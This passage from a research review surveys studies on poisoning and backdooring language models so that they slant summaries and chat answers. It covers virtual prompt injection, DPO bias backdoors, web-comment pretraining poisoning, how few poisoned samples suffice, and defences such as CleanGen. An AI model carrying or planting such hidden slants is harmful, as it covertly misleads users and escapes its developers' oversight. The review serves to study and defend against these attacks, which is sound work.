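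Influence scores are also unreliable on larger models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones, fine-tuned two models with seven billion weights each, and looked for the examples behind the models' harmful answers. With 20 of each, DataInf's top-ranked example was harmful 92.5% of the time. With 230 harmless examples, this fell to 7.3% for one model and 10% for the other. Harmful examples made up 8% of that mixture, so a random pick would have been harmful about as often.

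Li and colleagues attribute the failures partly to errors in the shortcuts and partly to the definition, since a model's weights can change without changing its behaviour. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, and fine-tuning often stops elsewhere. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result in *Under the Influence*, when they retrained small GPT-2-type models on controlled selections of data. On average the influential examples were relevant to the output, but they did not always have the property in question. For an attacker with a modest budget, a larger number of random examples might work nearly as well as influential ones, and neither of Thota and Nilizadeh's papers rules that out.

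### Changing a fact or a portrayal

A summary full of denials or insults is easy to recognise. In their 2026 paper, Thota and Nilizadeh tested sentiment inversion and toxicity alongside two new, less conspicuous objectives. For both new objectives, they had GPT-5-mini write the poisoned summaries and told it to preserve the length and most of the wording.

Factual distortion changes a single fact in each summary, preferably a name, organisation, place or date, or else an important number. In the earthquake story, it might change only the location, from central to western Turkey. A reader without the article can't notice the change. A victim's model can learn from such examples that a summary need not agree with its article on names and numbers, but it can't learn any particular false fact, because each example is different.

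Representational bias changes how summaries portray groups of people. The paper gives the example of summaries that disproportionately show men in leadership positions. The attacker swaps pronouns, job titles or descriptions of competence, or inserts a short phrase if the summary mentions no group. A summary might add the word "emotional" when describing a female chief executive but not a male one. Thota and Nilizadeh present this as a change that needn't affect the facts, which is true of some edits, but a wrong pronoun or job title is also a factual error.

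A single summary that describes a chief executive as emotional doesn't prove bias, because the description may be accurate. The bias would show only across many summaries, as would the one-sided omissions of a spun model.

The experiments covered six datasets and nine models, including Llama 3, Mistral and two versions of Qwen. The main results use between 5,000 and 30,000 training examples. The paper gives the poisoned share as 5% to 20% in some places and 2.5% to 50% in others. It is mainly about defence, so it reports how often the poisoned examples could be found and their effects removed, but not how often a poisoned model got a fact wrong or portrayed a group unfairly compared with a clean one. The two new objectives are plausible, but the published figures don't show how strong they are as attacks.

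### Poisoned models start to copy

A summariser is abstractive if it puts the content into new words and extractive if it copies sentences from the source. BART, T5 and Pegasus are abstractive, but in the 2024 experiments, Thota and Nilizadeh noticed that contrastive poison made these models more extractive. The shift began at 7.5% poison for BART and 10% for the other two.

A summary's extractiveness score is the average similarity between each of its sentences and the closest sentence in the source, measured by comparing their embeddings. A summary made entirely of copied sentences would score 1. In the 2026 experiments, clean sequence-to-sequence models scored 0.68 to 0.71 and the chatbot-type models 0.59 to 0.63. With 10% poison, the scores rose to between 0.77 and 0.90. All four kinds of poison raised the scores, with toxic and factual poison raising them the most. The increase from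 toxic poison is odd, because an insult that isn't in the source should lower the average.

High similarity doesn't always mean copying, since a close paraphrase also scores well. But the 2024 paper includes a clear example of copying, in which a poisoned model summarised an article about stolen private photographs of celebrities almost entirely in the article's own sentences. Before the poisoning, the model had summarised the article in its own words and wrongly stated that two of the victims had posted the pictures themselves. The copied summary avoids that mistake. Copying makes summaries disjointed, but it also leaves the model less room to invent facts, so this side effect of the poisoning has some benefit for the reader.

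Thota and Nilizadeh leave the cause open. A model may copy when its training summaries disagree with each other because copied text would match much of either kind. An honest summary of the book theft and a contrastive one draw opposite conclusions but share most of their words, and those words are in the article. In the denials about the roof and the ropes, the model seems to have combined the two behaviours by copying a source sentence and adding "not". A score based on embeddings would probably count such a sentence as a near-copy, because so little of it has changed.

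### Two different attacks

Spinning and trigger-free poisoning both exploit a victim who trains on other people's material, but they suit different purposes.

| | Slant tied to a name | Poisoning without a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries affected | Those of articles with the name | Potentially all |
| Poisoned share of the training data | 28% in the only test | 2.5% to 50%, with large effects on news from about 20% |
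| Source of the poisoned summaries | A spun model | A general-purpose language model |
| What else the attacker needs | A classifier's weights, to make the spun model | Graphics cards, if choosing examples by influence |
| What the attacker gains | Favourable or hostile coverage of one subject | A summariser that is unreliable, abusive or biased in general |

Only the attack with a trigger allows precise targeting. A company that wants good press has no use for a summariser that reverses the tone of every story, because it would also make competitors' failures sound like successes. Poisoning without a trigger therefore resembles sabotage more than propaganda. Representational bias is a partial exception, because it singles out groups of people without needing a trigger.

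The trigger also helps the attacker hide the poisoning in the finished model. A victim who reads fifty random summaries from a spun model will probably see nothing unusual, since few of the articles will contain the name. Fifty summaries from a strongly inverted model would include dozens of absurdities. Factual distortion falls between the two because it can affect any article, but readers have to compare names and numbers with the source to notice it.

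The advantage is less clear in the training data. Tens of thousands of articles containing the same name are easier to notice than a few hundred altered summaries on assorted subjects, at least if the alterations are small. An attacker who planted fewer articles with the name would be harder to catch, but would presumably get less slant.

Neither attack requires access to the victim's computers. Thota and Nilizadeh call theirs a white-box attack because calculating the influence scores requires a model's weights, but the attacker can use their own copy of the model. (The same paper also describes attacks on finished models through the opening sentences of articles, which need no access to the training.) In the attack that ties the slant to a name, training the spun model takes the most effort, but the model is only used to write summaries for the poisoned dataset. An attacker could instead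 ask a chatbot for favourable summaries of articles that mention the chosen company, and skip the pseudo-words and the 200,000 training steps. Neither pair of researchers tested this approach.

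## Do such attacks work on today's large language models?

BART can only summarise, but many people now get summaries by pasting an article into a general-purpose chatbot. The large language model behind the chatbot can also answer questions about the article, draft a reply to it and recommend one of the companies in it. A slant in such a model could therefore reach people who never ask for a summary.

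Chatbots can also write slanted examples on request, so attackers no longer face the shortage of examples that led Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov to use classifier-guided training. The attacker's remaining difficulty is getting the examples into somebody's training data.

After pre-training, most chatbots go through two kinds of fine-tuning. Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good answers, and preference training uses comparisons between a better and a worse answer. Researchers have tried to introduce a slant at each stage.

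### An instruction that nobody typed

The link between spinning and today's chatbots is an attack that Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) describe in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*. The attacker chooses a topic, such as Joe Biden, and an instruction, such as to describe him negatively. The poisoned model should then behave as if everyone who asks about Biden had added that instruction to their request:

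$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } x \oplus p & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{X}_t \\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the user's request, $\mathcal{X}_t$ is the set of all requests on the topic, $p$ is the hidden instruction (the "virtual prompt") and $\oplus$ joins two texts together. As with a meta-backdoor, the output can have any wording as long as it has the property the attacker wants. But the attacker specifies that property in ordinary language, so the attack doesn't need a classifier to recognise it.

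To make the poisoned data, the attacker collects requests about the topic and has a capable model answer them with the instruction attached. The attacker then pairs the original requests with the slanted answers. The instruction doesn't appear in these pairs, but a model trained on them can learn to give unfriendly answers about Biden.

Yan and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, a version of the Llama model with seven billion weights and 52,000 instruction-tuning examples. They replaced 1% of the examples, or 520, with poisoned ones. ChatGPT then judged the tone of the model's answers to 200 new requests per topic. They trained a separate model for each topic and direction:

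| Topic | Negative answers, clean model | With negative poison | Positive answers, clean model | With positive poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 44.5% | 82.5% | 93% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 72% | 82% | 97% |
| Abortion | 10% | 32% | 35.5% | 73% |

The model that wrote the slanted answers was negative about Biden only 44% of the time when given the instruction, so Alpaca had learned about as much slant as it could from that model. Openly adding the instruction to requests to a clean Alpaca produced only 11% negative answers, so training on examples evidently changed this model's answers more than giving it the instruction did.

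The slant barely spread beyond Biden. The model poisoned to be negative about him gave negative answers about Kamala Harris 1.5% of the time, up from zero, and its answers about Donald Trump hardly changed. Its quality rating on general requests was 5.0 out of 10, compared with 5.1 for the clean model, but on requests about Biden the rating fell from 7.3 to 5.3. GPT-4 rated the text of the answers, so the ratings could reflect one-sidedness that a word-overlap score like ROUGE would miss.

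Some of the slanted answers are subtle. Asked about Biden's position on gun violence, the poisoned model listed his proposals and then added that many critics think they don't go far enough. The lion summary was slanted in the same way, by adding last week's mauling. Some requests, like some articles, are hard to slant. For example, the question of which president Biden served under has only one right answer. Yan and colleagues think such requests explain why adding more poisoned data eventually stopped strengthening the attack.

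The attack also works on somewhat newer models. Through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, Yan and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of negative answers about Biden from 0.5% to 29%. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) includes a test of biased recommendations on Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, in which virtual prompt injection succeeded 55% of the time with 10 poisoned examples and 94% with 100. In the method that *AutoBackdoor* proposes, an AI agent does everything from writing the examples to running the training. This method succeeded 61% of the time with 10 examples and 89% with 100, so the labour involved is also no longer much of an obstacle for attackers.

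### When the attacker builds the model

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, by Anudeep Das and colleagues at the University of Waterloo, studies an attacker who trains a model and then offers it to the public. This attacker can poison all of the fine-tuning data, whereas one who slips examples into someone else's data has to limit how many they add. The study covers more than 1,000 evaluations, mostly on the Llama 2 chatbot with seven billion weights, using Yan and colleagues' three topics and poisoning 5%, 33%, 50% or 100% of the data.

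Two of the five attacks use words as triggers, such as "honestly" or "truck". CBA (composite backdoor attack) needs several trigger words in different parts of the prompt. EmbedX finds an embedding that sets off the behaviour, then moves the embeddings of ordinary words towards it. The other three respond to the topic, however the user phrases the request. One is virtual prompt injection, in which GPT-4 writes the slanted answers. Another is supervised fine-tuning, which is ordinary training on examples, in this case slanted answers from Llama 2 itself.

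The last attack uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training. Each example has a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, $\pi_{ref}$ is the original model's probability, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains more probability than the rejected one. The attacker labels the slanted answer as preferred and the model's normal answer as rejected.

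Another language model, GPT-5-nano, rated how negative each answer was, and Das and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The clean chatbot scored 0.13 for negativity. The table shows averages over the three topics and four amounts of poison. The last column shows how the models with a negative slant scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which the clean chatbot scored 0.46.

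| Attack | Trigger | Negativity after positive poison | Negativity after negative poison | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | words | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| EmbedX | words | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Virtual prompt injection | topic | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | topic | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| DPO | topic | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers generally work better than word triggers for a negative slant. Most of that advantage comes from virtual prompt injection, which used training answers written by GPT-4. Supervised fine-tuning, which used Llama 2's own answers, did no better than the word triggers. So the quality of the slanted examples may matter more than the type of trigger. Das and colleagues also suspect that GPT-4's writing explains why virtual prompt injection did so well.

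Some odd results also don't show up in the averages. Supervised fine-tuning had almost no effect at up to 50% poison, with scores between 0.11 and 0.17, but at 100% the scores were 0.24 to 0.58. A model fine-tuned only on hostile data may be hostile about everything, which these scores can't show because they cover only the three target topics. The most negative model, at 0.61, was a DPO model with only 5% poison about Biden. But it scored 0.21 on MMLU, below the roughly 0.25 expected from guessing among the four options, so the training had probably broken it.

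In half of the runs, the attacker added the slanted answer to the end of an ordinary one, to make the slant harder to remove without damaging the model. This raised virtual prompt injection's average negativity from 0.37 to 0.48 but lowered CBA's from 0.21 to 0.17. There was no clear pattern overall.

### Is praise harder to plant than criticism?

No attack with positive poison brought the negativity score below 0.10, only 0.03 less than the clean chatbot's. With DPO, the poison even made the chatbot slightly more negative. Yan and colleagues had earlier found that positive poison had less effect than negative poison, which they explained by chatbots already being positive about most things.

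Das and colleagues think positive slant is also harder to learn. They tested this by measuring how well the clean chatbot predicted the two sets of training answers. For Biden, the perplexity was 7.24 for the positive answers and 5.39 for the negative ones, so the model typically gave each token a probability of about 14% in a positive answer and 19% in a negative one. The gap was smaller for OpenAI (7.53 and 6.03) and smallest for abortion (6.07 and 5.59). Even for abortion, the differences per token added up to an average log-probability gap of 9.77 over a whole answer, which makes a negative answer typically about 17,000 times as likely as its positive counterpart. Training therefore has to raise the probability of the positive answers by more to make them likely.

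This is reasonable evidence about these training answers, but it doesn't show that the clean chatbot leans negative, since its own answers scored 0.13. The positive examples may just have been more effusive than anything the chatbot would normally write.

The rating scale is a bigger problem. Its zero point covers every answer without negativity, whether neutral or glowing, so a chatbot that went from polite to adoring would get nearly the same score. The scale that Yan and colleagues used has separate labels for neutral and positive, and with it the difference between praise and criticism looks much smaller. On abortion, the only topic where the clean Alpaca was not already mostly positive, positive poison changed 37.5% of the answers and negative poison 22%. Positive poison also did better on the other two topics, measured as a share of the answers that still had room to change:

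| Topic | Share converted by negative poison | Share converted by positive poison |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 45% | 60% |
| OpenAI | 70% | 83% |
| Abortion | 24% | 58% |

The safer conclusion is that positive spin adds little when a chatbot's output is already full of praise. News summaries from an ordinary BART model left more room for praise, and spinning them positively was about as hard as spinning them negatively. The Llama 2 results are consistent with this.

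### Two defences and their price

Das and colleagues then tried to remove the slant with two existing defences, without giving either one the trigger. The first, CROW, uses no model other than the suspect one. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each passing numbers to the next. CROW's inventors observed that these numbers change smoothly from layer to layer when the input is clean, but abruptly when it contains a trigger. CROW therefore fine-tunes the model to make the changes smooth.

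CleanGen leaves the suspect model as it is and runs a second, trusted model beside it. When the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the trusted one does, CleanGen replaces it with a token from the trusted model. For the attacks with a negative slant, the results were:

| Attack | Negativity before | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU before | After CROW | After CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
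| CBA | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| EmbedX | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Virtual prompt injection | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| DPO | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

(For the last two attacks, the paper prints average MMLU scores of 0.24 after CleanGen, but the individual results lie between 0.44 and 0.47. The table uses averages of those.)

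CROW failed against the strongest attack, and in some versions it made the slant worse. One model's negativity about Biden rose from 0.45 to 0.67. CROW also damaged every model. After supervised fine-tuning and CROW, the chatbot scored 0.32 on MMLU, not far above guessing. Models with a positive slant sometimes ended up more negative than the clean chatbot. A defender who doesn't know which models are poisoned would have to accept this damage for all of them.

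CleanGen removed nearly all of the slant without any such loss. Das and colleagues say it doubles the computation, since two models have to be in memory at once. But in their tests, the trusted model was the original Llama 2 chatbot from which they had made the poisoned ones. A defender who has a clean copy of the same model could use that instead. CleanGen makes sense when the suspect model has learned something useful that the clean one lacks, and MMLU doesn't test for that.

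### Poison in website comments

An attacker without access to the fine-tuning data can still write on the internet, where pre-training text comes from. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of what strangers post in comment sections ends up in training data. They worked with saved pages from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of the web, and posted nothing on real websites. They replaced the comments on these pages with their own text and put the pages through the cleaning steps for Dolma 3, an open training set.

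| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion of the page to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page survives the filters for format, language and quality | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

The filters evaluate whole pages, so whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the rest of the page. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time. Having GPT-4.1 revise the planted comments over several rounds did not noticeably increase how often they got through.

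Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. The 0.13% figure assumes that an attacker can post on every page with comments. According to their count of comment platforms, only about 23% of such pages accept comments from people without an account. Counting only those pages lowers the estimate to 0.03%, less than Wikipedia's share. An attacker can register accounts, but that takes time and leaves traces.

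Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. This removes crude poison, such as planted passages of random characters, of which only 1.2% survived. Planted claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, because they are ordinary sentences and a faithful paraphrase keeps their meaning. Slant is therefore much more likely to survive rewriting than most other kinds of poison.

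Graf and colleagues also tested whether such claims would change a model. They trained small models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights from scratch, mixing in claims that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They then compared the probabilities the models gave to pairs of new sentences that differed only in having the two names swapped. A score of 50% means no preference.

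| Model size | Clean | 0.001% poison | 0.1% poison | Clean, after instruction tuning | 0.001% poison, after | 0.1% poison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 58.3% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 58.2% | 63.9% |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 59.8% | 73.0% | 54.8% | 59.0% | 59.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.0% |

Pre-training clearly gave the models a preference, but instruction tuning on clean data removed most of it, especially in the larger models. Even at a hundred times the lowest dose, the largest model kept only 2.6 points of a 19-point shift. With only 20 test items for each pair of companies, a difference that small could easily be noise, and users would be unlikely to notice it in a chatbot's recommendations.

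### How much poison is enough?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) challenged the assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of a model's training text. Researchers used to state the amount of poison as a percentage, which made large models look safe, because even 0.1% of a large model's training text is far more than most attackers could supply. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, using poisoned documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

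At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made hardly any difference. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of updates on the poisoned data, and that clean updates in between do little to undo them.

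Graf and colleagues' figures fit this idea, although they held the percentage of poison constant. Their models were trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so 0.001% is roughly 26,000 tokens of poison for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. The shift before instruction tuning grew from 3.0 to 11.2 points. Larger models may also learn more from each example, so the number of copies may not be the only cause.

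The best figures on how the amount of poisoned data affects slant in a chatbot's answers come from Yan and colleagues. When 26 of Alpaca's 52,000 training examples were poisoned, 26% of its answers about Biden were negative. This rose to 40% with 52 poisoned examples and 44.5% with 520. But they did not vary the amount of clean data on other subjects, so their results don't show whether the number or the percentage of poisoned examples matters. In another attack, Phantom Transfer, the percentage matters.

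Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents shouldn't be treated as a universal threshold. Gibberish is easy to learn because it looks the same in every context, whereas a slant has to suit each article. Souly and colleagues also measured their pre-training attacks before any instruction tuning. In a related experiment, where a trigger made a model switch from English to German, further clean training slowly weakened the backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports results after a full course of later training. With 0.1% of the pre-training data poisoned, the backdoor still appeared in at least one of 32 attempts in 20% of test cases. At 0.01% and below, that fell to at most 1.4% of cases, although 0.01% is still far more than the 0.00016% in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

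### When clean data helps the attacker

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where a poison had no effect without clean examples. This is surprising because one would expect clean examples to weaken a poison or leave its effect unchanged.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its answers contained only numbers, with no German words. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up a trait from such data if it started out as a copy of the model that wrote the data. A copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists to the training data that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or none, the copy answered Michael's everyday questions in German 72% of the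 time and still answered everyone else in English.

Longer training doesn't explain this, because the same number of steps on the poison alone produced no German. It also didn't work without the name. With a fixed total of 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest at 30% poison, where 58.7% of the answers were in German, and disappeared at 0% and 100%.

Clarke and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the poisoned examples. Each contains both the name Michael and the task of continuing a list, so either could be the reason for the German influence. The task is more prominent, so the model learns to associate the trait with the task. Ordinary conversations have no lists to continue, so the trait doesn't appear in them. Training on clean lists as well teaches the model that the task doesn't go with the trait, so it associates the trait with the name instead.

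They express this in a simple regression model, where $L$ is the share of the trait that appears in a conversation with Michael:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

$n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives an $L$ of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. With only 100 poisoned examples, $L$ would be 6% however much clean data there was. In the experiment, the model likewise needed about 500 poisoned lists before it learned anything.

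This doesn't really contradict Souly and colleagues, because their experiments always included the contrast that the attack needs. In their fine-tuning data, each harmful request that contained the trigger and got a compliant answer had a counterpart that lacked the trigger and got a refusal. In pre-training, the ordinary documents provided the contrast, so more clean data could add little.

Yan and colleagues saw clean data work against the attacker. They kept the poison about Biden at 0.5% of the data and added unslanted answers about Biden. When these made up 1% of the data, the share of negative answers fell from 44.5% to 13%. So the effect of clean data depends on what it has in common with the poison:

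| Clean data | Example | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, no trigger | Lists of numbers for other users | Can strengthen it, or make it possible |
| Trigger, but no slant | Fair answers about Biden | Weakens it |
| Unrelated | General questions and answers | No help to the attacker in most tests, and can weaken it |

A developer who tests a purchased dataset by training a model on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong, yet still end up with a backdoor after mixing it with other training data. But most of the experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* concern traits that the poisoned examples don't openly show. Slanted answers or summaries openly show their slant, so attacks that use them are unlikely to depend on this mixing.

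One of the smaller experiments, on an image classifier, may be a closer parallel. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The classifier learned to read these patched digits as 7s with or without extra clean data, but the clean data made the patch work much more often on digits they had never poisoned. The classifier read 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s without the clean data and 60.5% with it. By analogy, though none of these studies tested it, slanted summaries of articles about a company might teach a chatbot to slant such summaries with or without ordinary summaries in the same dataset, while the ordinary summaries might help the slant spread to its advice about the company.

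### From chat answers to summaries

Few of these experiments involve summaries:

| Study | What the tests examined | Summaries? |
|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov | Tone of summaries with a trigger name | Yes |
| Thota and Nilizadeh | Summaries after poisoning without a trigger | Yes |
| Yan and colleagues | Tone of chat answers, and inserted code | No |
| *AutoBackdoor* | Biased recommendations | No |
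| Das and colleagues | Tone of chat answers | No |
| Graf and colleagues | Probabilities of sentences about rival companies | No |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish, language switching, harmful compliance | No |
| Clarke and colleagues | Language, persona and harmful answers in chat; digits | No |

Among the studies covered here, only Thota and Nilizadeh tested chatbot-type models on summaries, and their attack used no trigger. They note that fine-tuning sets for summarisation are small, so each example has a disproportionate influence. None of the studies tested whether a current chatbot can be poisoned to produce summaries with a slant tied to a name.

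A chatbot can probably learn to connect a name with a tone from a few dozen examples, because that doesn't depend on what the user asks for. The percentages may not carry over to summaries, because a summary has to follow an article, whereas a request to discuss Biden's health policy leaves the model free to choose its facts. Classifier-guided training likewise worked far better on GPT-2's free text than on BART's summaries.

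A slant may also weaken when the task changes. Yan and colleagues trained Alpaca to insert a harmless line of code whenever it wrote a Python program from a description. They then tested it on completing half-written programs, and it inserted the line 39.6% of the time, compared with 95.7% for the teacher model, which was openly instructed to insert it. They give the change of task as one of three possible reasons for the gap. A model poisoned to slant its chat answers about a company could likewise show a weaker slant when the user asks for a summary.

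The evidence on whether larger models are easier to slant is mixed. In Yan and colleagues' tests with a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power, the share of negative answers about Biden rose steadily from 33% in a model with seven billion weights to 40.5% in one with 65 billion. In Graf and colleagues' tests on much smaller models, instruction tuning removed more of the slant as size increased. Yan's team poisoned the instruction-tuning data and Graf's poisoned the pre-training data, so both results could hold for the same chatbot. If they do, the few thousand examples a company buys for fine-tuning deserve more suspicion than the billions of web pages used in pre-training.

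## How realistic is the threat outside the laboratory?

There is no publicly documented case of anyone deliberately slanting a deployed summariser through its training. Semgrep, a company that makes tools for finding security flaws in software, acknowledges in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026) that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning any widely used open-source model. A security company has no commercial reason to play down the danger, which makes the admission more credible.

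Semgrep's statement is weak evidence, though, because the same article argues that nobody can reliably find a backdoor in a model. The statement also covers only models that the public can download, not the closed ones behind the most popular chatbots. Slant would also be among the last kinds of tampering to be discovered. A stolen password or a crashed server prompts an investigation, but a reader who gets an upbeat summary of a company's results has no reason to complain.

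The answer also depends on what counts as slanting. Developers routinely train their models to refuse some requests and handle some subjects in a particular way. Semgrep points out that one user may call this alignment and another poisoning. If a company trained a model to describe the company's products favourably, the model's summaries would be slanted without an attacker in the usual sense.

Malicious files on model-sharing sites are a documented problem, but they differ from slanted summarisers. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by the security firm JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models (less than 0.04%) on Hugging Face, the largest of these sites. Such code can attack the computer that opens the file, and a scanner can look for it. A slanted summariser needs no malicious code, because the slant is in the weights.

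### The cost of a poisoned model

In July 2026 several outlets reported that a researcher had poisoned an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) for under $100. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that it took about an hour. The reports go back to one person, Katie Paxton-Fear, whom the Taiwanese outlet TechNews describes as a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep (*AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*, 2026). ThreatCluster's digest of press coverage, *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026), lists an article in The Register on 16 July as the earliest report and says that she used ten malicious training examples. Her backdoor let an attacker run code remotely and was unrelated to the tone of a text.

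AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* is a first-hand account of a similar experiment. One person trained several models to insert a potentially malicious piece of code whenever they edited a file belonging to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Training each model took one graphics card and between 14 minutes and a few hours. In the tests, the models inserted the code every time they edited a kernel file and behaved normally on every other task.

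A slant is probably somewhat harder to plant than a piece of code, because it has to suit each article. But Yan and colleagues needed only a few dozen poisoned examples to slant a chatbot's answers about Joe Biden, so the training would not cost much. An attacker's larger problem is getting somebody to use the slanted model.

flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply on a security blog, makes this point with some force. Every file has a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from its contents, and changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. A company that insists on the official release and checks its hash won't load a stranger's altered copy by accident. According to flyingpenguin, the greater risk of a silent swap is with hosted models, because the provider can replace the weights at any time and the customer has no file to check.

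That argument works against an attacker who alters a finished model and passes it off as the original. But the hash proves only that the file is the one the publisher uploaded, so it doesn't help if the official release is itself poisoned, a possibility AISLE also raises. Nor does it help a company that wants a summariser for legal or medical texts and picks a specialised version by a publisher it has never heard of.

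Security companies are taking both supply-chain routes seriously, but mostly for models that write software. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post by Microsoft's security researchers, warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to malicious code running on a victim's computer. Criminals have an obvious use for a computer they can control, whereas a slanted summary is useful only if it changes what people think or buy.

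### Slant by instruction

Someone who runs a summarising service can tell the model what tone to take. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, an instruction to stress the optimistic side shifted the tone slightly more than a mild steering vector did. The operator needs no training data and can change the instruction at any time.

Training can sometimes slant a model more than instructions can. Yan and colleagues' poisoned Alpaca was far more negative about Biden than a clean Alpaca that they explicitly told to be negative. But Alpaca was a weak model from 2023, and models have since become much better at following instructions.

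Some AI agents also store notes about their user and consult them later, so a stored note can work as a standing instruction. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) reports an experiment in which a note in memory changed which news outlets six models cited. Notes about preferred outlets, a Republican identity or a distrust of the media all had an effect. A note about houseplants, included to check that the content was responsible, produced no detectable change on any of five measures, including the share of answers that cited misinformation, which changed by 0.0 points (plus or minus 3). A Democratic identity had a clear effect only when compared with the houseplant note, not with an empty memory. Choosing sources is different from choosing words, but a summary of left-wing outlets will differ from a summary of right-wing ones even if the model reports both faithfully.

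Outsiders can also try to slant summaries by hiding an instruction in an email or web page that the model will read, which is called indirect prompt injection. This can work because a language model receives the operator's instructions and the text to summarise as one sequence of tokens, and has to learn to treat them differently. Developers train their models to ignore such instructions and add filters to catch them. An instruction that gets past these defences normally affects only the summaries of texts that contain it, and the text remains as evidence.

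### False pages

An attacker can also leave the model alone and give it something false to summarise. AI search tools find web pages that seem relevant to a question and write an answer from them, so a faithful summary of a false page is false. Underhill (2026), in *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers*, describes research in which manipulated public web content influenced the answers. (GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing pages so that AI systems will use them.)

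AI summaries can mislead readers even when there is no attacker and the developer has no intention to deceive. *New sources of inaccuracy?* recounts that in February 2025, Google's AI Overview presented an April Fool's story about "microscopic bees powering computers" as fact.

Planting false pages is less reliable than slanting a model. The pages compete with every other page on the subject, so the attacker can't be sure that the search tool will pick them. There may be few other pages about a new product or an unknown politician, so the method suits some of the cases in which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov saw a use for model spinning.

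### The first sentence

Summarisers rely heavily on the opening of a text, a tendency that researchers call lead bias. They learn it from news articles, where journalists put the most important facts first. A summariser that combines several articles may also favour whichever comes first.

Besides their poisoning experiments, Thota and Nilizadeh tested in 2024 whether an attacker could exploit this tendency without any access to the model. They made small changes to the opening sentences of the first article in a set and checked whether the summary still included those sentences. The table shows how often it did, as a percentage, for news articles from MultiNews. The results for T5 and Pegasus, the other two older summarisers, were much like those for BART.

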